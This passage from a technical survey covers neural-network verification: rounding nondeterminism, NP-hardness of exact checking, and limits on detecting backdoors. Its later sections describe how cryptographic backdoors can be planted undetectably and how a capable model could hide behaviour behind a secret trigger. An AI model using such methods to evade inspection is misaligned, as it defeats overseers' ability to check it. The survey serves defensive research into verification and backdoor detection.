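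Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a borderline counterexample can no longer count against a valid proof. The fixed software makes the decision reproducible, but it also rounds its output, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might fail on another computer.

### Fixing the order of operations

If every request goes through the same operations in the same order, its answer no longer depends on the batch, and a verifier needs to cover only one order. The simplest method is to use one conservative kernel for each operator. In Thinking Machines Lab's first version, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55 seconds, or to 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%.

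Another approach keeps the usual kernels but always gives them batches of the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding. In tests with batches of four, *BlockLock* (2026) found that a fixed shape increased response time by 5.4 to 6.9%, whereas batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it.

Xin and colleagues use dataflow analysis. Many fast kernels already add each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. The batch affects the result only because the serving software looks at it when choosing a kernel and its settings. Detent, their system, removes this influence in three steps:

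1. Engineers write the selection code in a small language that an analyser can read, and the analyser turns it into a dependence graph. For the attention kernels of one Llama model, the graph has 8,076 values. Of the 26 final choices, three depend on the batch.
2. A solver finds the smallest set of values that blocks every path from the batch to those choices.
3. The system replaces the values in that set with constants, which it tunes in advance for the expected traffic.

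This enforces non-interference, so the batch cannot affect the choice of kernel. On the main test models, responses took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the serving programs' own deterministic modes. Tuning the constants for the wrong kind of traffic can make responses slower, up to 4.17 times in one case. The analysis covers only the selection code, so users must make sure that the kernels themselves are batch-invariant. Answers may change if the operator moves the model to different hardware, and quantisation with one scale for the whole batch would still let requests affect one another.

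### Integer networks and wider bounds

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no number exceeds the available range. In 32-bit integers, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is always 1. Jia and Rinard describe how to get a similar effect with floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is at most E and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact answer.

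A verifier can then be both sound and complete for the network that actually runs. But the owner has to train or convert the network to use coarser numbers, which may reduce its accuracy, and a proof about the original network does not apply to the new one.

For ordinary floating-point networks, proving a slightly stronger property to leave room for rounding error guarantees nothing unless that error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard give the example of verifying a region of size 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Murray's altered weights show how large the error can become.

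Murray calculates such a limit. Let m be the gap between the network's highest score and another class's score, and let L be the most that this gap can change per unit of change in the input. The original certifier accepts an image if m > Lε for every other class. In simplified form, Murray's condition is

m > Lε + D,

where D bounds the effect of rounding at the image and everywhere within distance ε of it. The method also proves that no number becomes too large for the format. It takes milliseconds per image and certifies nearly as many images as before on most of the networks tested. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, though measuring the network's rounding in higher precision before deployment recovered most of it.

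The method covers only fully connected ReLU networks so far. It correctly rejects the certificates that Murray showed to be false, but it certifies nothing for the maliciously altered networks or in 16-bit arithmetic. GPUPoly, an older verifier that allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Checking the deployed program

A verifier could instead analyse the code that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates networks into C and checks them with tools that model floating-point arithmetic exactly. According to Murray, its largest benchmark network has 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of the benchmark problems.

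Sampling works on much larger models but gives a weaker guarantee. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a model and its compiled version on random variations of an input and estimates how often their predictions differ. If the two disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests still have a 37% chance of finding no disagreement. Showing with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no disagreements.

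Li and colleagues applied this one-in-a-thousand limit to 840 combinations of input and compiler. They accepted 817, rejected four and could not decide on 19. The method treats both programs as black boxes, so it needs no access to the compiler's code, but it assumes each answer is independent of the other inputs in the batch. It also covers only the chosen distribution of inputs, so it offers little protection against a rare trigger.

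Outsiders can also check a deployed model by running the same request again. *DiFR* (2025) points out that one exact comparison is enough if the model, software and hardware are the same and the kernels are batch-invariant. But providers often use different GPUs and their own kernels, so an honest provider's output may not match exactly. A checker then has to allow some difference and decide how much rounding alone could explain.

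## What is hard or impossible to decide from the weights

Better software can reduce the problems that rounding causes, but other limits would remain even with exact arithmetic and full access to the weights. An exact answer may take too long to compute, there may be no procedure that always finds one, or someone may have built the network to defeat inspection.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

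Branch and bound can take exponential time. The main reason to doubt that any complete method can always avoid this comes from a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or negated variables, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses this example:

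```
(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x2 or x3 or x4)
```

Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. The construction in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives each clause one ReLU, which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

```
c1 = ReLU(1 - x1 - x2 - x3)
c2 = ReLU(x1 - x2 + x3 - 1)
c3 = ReLU(x2 - x3 - x4)
y1 = 1 - c1 - c2 - c3
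```

For inputs of 0 and 1, y1 equals 1 exactly when all the clauses are true. But the inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If all four are 1/2, then c1, c2 and c3 are 0 and y1 is 1. The same would happen with any 3-SAT formula, even one with no solution, so the network needs a second output to detect such inputs:

y2 = Σᵢ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)).

Each term is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. One such input is (0, 1, 1, 0).

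To prove that no such input exists, a verifier must prove that the formula has no solution. The network needs only one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so a complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, verification is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for either would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Whether a fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

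*Reluplex* (2017) gave an early version of this proof, with a different condition meant to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that every number between 0 and 1 satisfies that condition, and replaces it with the one above.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition contains 100 networks of this kind, half of them built from formulas that have a solution. The formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, solved all 100. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns how worst-case running time grows with size.

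### Bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, 3-SAT might have an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would have ruled this out. It held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) notes that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations found by their AI models, and that a simpler one followed within about a month.

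Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

For large enough n, this is less than 2^(cn) for any c, but the saving appears very slowly. At a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is still about 0.97, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant in the O. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

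In verification, the refutation affects results about exhaustive search. A ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and a verifier can get an exact answer by checking them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method is essentially optimal if ETH is true. It also proves similar bounds for deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another, and for computing a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input.

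These lower bounds have lost their support but may still be true. The refutation also does not provide a faster verifier. The encoding above turns formulas into networks, but using the new algorithm for verification would require turning a network's arithmetic into a formula, with many true-or-false variables for each number. Computational Complexity describes the same obstacle for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

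Froese and colleagues also proved results that do not depend on ETH. Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. For two-layer networks, the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Under a standard assumption that the refutation does not affect, no algorithm for it can have a running time that is a polynomial in the network's size times a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

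### Searching for a trigger

Disproving robustness around an image takes only one bad input. A backdoor trigger is harder to search for because it has to work on many inputs. The analyst has to decide whether

there is a trigger t such that, for every input x in some set, adding t to x produces the attacker's chosen answer.

Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks when the trigger's values come from a finite list. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, where each switch between "there is" and "for every" adds a level. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely, no polynomial number of robustness checks can replace the search over triggers.

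Wurm proved that deciding non-interference exactly is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard as ordinary verification. The Batch Isolation Checker avoids this difficulty by ignoring the values of nearly all weights and accepting some false alarms.

If the weights are uncertain, for example because a memory fault might change them, unknown weights in different layers multiply one another. Verification is then as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs. Repair also treats weights as unknown, which helps explain why practical methods change one layer at a time or keep the weights in later layers fixed.

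### Hard cases and ordinary networks

One objection is that nobody deploys networks made from logic puzzles. The hard cases may depend on precisely chosen weights, so a little random noise might make them easy.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that noise is not enough. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses as a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is

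(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It is already NP-hard to tell formulas with u = 0 from those with u ≥ m/10, and the maximum outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30. Noise in the weights has a larger total effect in larger networks, but so does this gap. With a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

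A sound and complete verifier therefore cannot have polynomial expected running time on noisy versions of every network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and competition results show that many are not. Someone who trained their own network can reasonably run a verifier and see whether it finishes. This is less reassuring when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, who can use a tool like ReluSplitter to make it hard to verify.

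### Models that can write without limit

Exact verification is possible in principle for a network with a fixed graph, but a language model that feeds its output back into itself may never stop. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) proves that transformers can simulate any computer program, given unlimited steps and unlimited numerical precision.

Suppose such a model simulates a program and writes "done" if the program finishes. An analyser that could always decide whether a model will ever write "done" could also decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. So for these idealised models, no algorithm can always decide whether a reply will end, whether a forbidden phrase will appear, or whether two models will give the same reply. The same problem arises for an agent with unlimited external memory. Some cases can still be easy,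 such as a model with a filter that removes the forbidden phrase.

A real model with a fixed context window and fixed precision has a finite number of states. If GPT-2 always chooses the most probable token and reads only the last 1,024 tokens, those tokens determine the next one. There are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible windows, so one must eventually recur, and the text repeats from then on. Running the model until this happened would, in principle, reveal its entire output.

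A limit on length also makes these questions decidable. For one prompt, the analyser can run the model up to the limit, but it would need about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ runs to cover every prompt of 1,000 tokens.

In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples its tokens at random could write any text within the length limit. Knowing that a given text is possible is therefore of little use to a safety analyst, who would need to know how probable it is.

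### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Complexity results don't rule out that most backdoors are easy to find. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can use cryptography to plant one that is hard to find.

A trainer can hide a backdoor from an inspector who can only run the model by adding a check for a digital signature. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, the inspector cannot find an input that activates the backdoor. But anyone who can read the graph and weights may notice the signature check.

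Their stronger result allows the inspector to see the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the hidden layer is random and training sets only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b)).

An honest trainer draws the list of numbers g from a normal distribution. The dishonest trainer picks a secret direction s and chooses each g so that it looks normally distributed but g · s is close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Then

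φ(x + s) = cos(2π(g · x + b) + 2π(g · s)) ≈ −φ(x).

Adding s to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, and therefore the classifier's answer.

The proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem is hard. Here, this means that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish normally distributed samples from samples with a hidden periodic direction like s. An efficient test for the backdoor would break this assumption. Solving CLWE efficiently would also give efficient quantum algorithms for lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The refutation of ETH shows that a widely used hardness assumption can be wrong, but it does not provide a way to solve CLWE.

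Wurm points out that neither this result nor the one about searching for triggers implies the other. Wurm's result needs no cryptographic assumption, but many cases could still be easy. The cryptographic result rules out efficient detection of backdoors planted in one particular way. Childress and colleagues observe that such attacks blur the distinction between inspecting the weights and only being able to run the model.

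This result assumes that the inspector does not control the random numbers used in training. A client who supplied them and could repeat the training exactly would notice the substitution. Random Fourier features are also much simpler than a modern language model, although Bogdanov and colleagues' later construction works for deep networks.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies which kinds of function can be defended against backdoors. In its game, the attacker receives a random trigger and changes a function's answer on it, while changing almost no other answers. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. An analyst who inspects a model before deployment has a different task, because they don't yet have a suspicious input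 to check.

If functions of the relevant kind are efficiently learnable, the defender can succeed by training a copy on the altered function's outputs for random inputs. These inputs will almost certainly not include the trigger, so the copy is likely to give the original function's output on the trigger. A disagreement between the copy and the altered function then exposes the trigger.

For some functions, such as decision trees, the defender can use the function's structure instead of having to learn the function. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. If all inputs are equally likely, many of them follow any given short path through the tree, so a change that affects very few inputs normally requires a long path. The defender can follow the given input through the tree and treat an unusually long path as suspicious.

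If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, then provably no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on fixed-size inputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, given two programs of equal size that compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which one was scrambled. Neural networks can represent polynomial-size circuits, so a defence with a guarantee has to rely on some restriction on the network or how it was produced.

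### Whether ordinary training would hide a behaviour

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training would produce a cryptographically hidden backdoor by accident. In the cryptographic constructions, someone deliberately uses a secret key, which ordinary training doesn't have. Gradient descent also works by making small improvements, so it has difficulty learning functions such as a signature check, where an almost correct version is no better than a random one.

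Superposition and structureless noise can make a behaviour hard to find even if nobody has used cryptography to hide it. Developers could make the problem worse by training a model until a detector stops reporting an unwanted behaviour, since this might favour versions of the behaviour that the detector misses.

A capable model could also use existing cryptography. For example, it could behave differently only when a prompt contained the prime factors of a particular large number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but an inspector who did not know them could not write a prompt that triggers the behavior. The inspector might still find the check itself in the weights.

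Ordinary training seems unlikely to hide a behaviour as thoroughly as Goldwasser and colleagues' method does, but current methods for reading weights could fail to detect a behaviour that is hidden much less thoroughly.

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a conjecture about whether structure can be hidden completely. The conjecture concerns random reversible circuits and a property that such a circuit would have only by an extraordinary coincidence. If it is true, every circuit with the property has a short explanation that an efficient checker would accept, and for nearly all random circuits the same checker would reject every explanation. Finding the accepted explanation might still be infeasible, but someone who built the circuit, or watched its construction, might be able to supply it.

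### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure.

Suppose the correct answer f(x) is 1 if a list of bits x contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For any other list r of the same length,

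f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r),

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, applied bit by bit to lists. Instead of asking the model about x, the owner chooses r at random, asks about x ⊕ r and r, and combines the two answers. Each of these inputs is uniformly random by itself. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x is the trigger. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

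The owner doesn't need to decide whether the model has a backdoor or have access to its weights. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for data whose correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant Fourier components. No comparable formula connects the right reply to one prompt with the right replies to random prompts, so the method does not transfer to language models. Distillation and further training apply more widely but lack such a guarantee.

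### Estimates in place of proofs

When a proof is too expensive, an analyst can estimate how often a network does something. Probabilistic abstract interpretation passes probabilities through the graph instead of sets of possible values. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, describe it in terms of three maps. G turns an abstract description into a probability distribution over actual values, f carries out the network's operation on that distribution, and A turns the result back into an abstract description. The rule for the operation is therefore

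f♯ = A f G.

In one example, a network applies ReLU to the sum of two inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3. The abstract description records only the probabilities that a number is negative, zero or positive, which are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7 for each input. After the ReLU, the result is zero with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7, which is exactly right.

The description discards information that a later layer might need. Suppose the next layer responds only when the sum is 6, but the analysis records only that the sum is positive with probability 3/7. Spreading this probability evenly over the values 1 to 6 gives each a probability of 1/14, which is too high for 6 (true probability 1/49) and too low for 1 (true probability 6/49). Zhang and Wiklicky accordingly describe the method as giving an average-case picture that is not safe in the way ordinary abstract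 interpretation is.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from ARC, proposes estimators that treat quantities as independent until someone supplies a reason to think they are connected. This avoids the main obstacle to compact proofs, because one can assume that many small errors largely cancel without proving it. The estimate can be badly wrong if the errors are connected in a way nobody has noticed.

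Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested practical methods for estimating how often a model's most probable next token is a particular rare one, on prompts drawn from a specified distribution. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities were between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, too small to estimate from a modest number of samples.

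Importance sampling estimates how often a model would output a rare token by searching for prompts that produce it, then correcting for having chosen them deliberately. Activation extrapolation makes the same estimate by fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding suitable prompts, so it would probably miss a trigger protected by cryptography. Activation extrapolation does not need an example of the rare output, so it might eventually help with behaviours that nobody can trigger on demand.

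An accurate estimate of how often a network misbehaves on random inputs could still miss a backdoor, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. The probability that a random input would activate the image backdoor inserted by Clifford and colleagues' altered compiler is about 10⁻⁹⁰, but the attacker could activate it every time.
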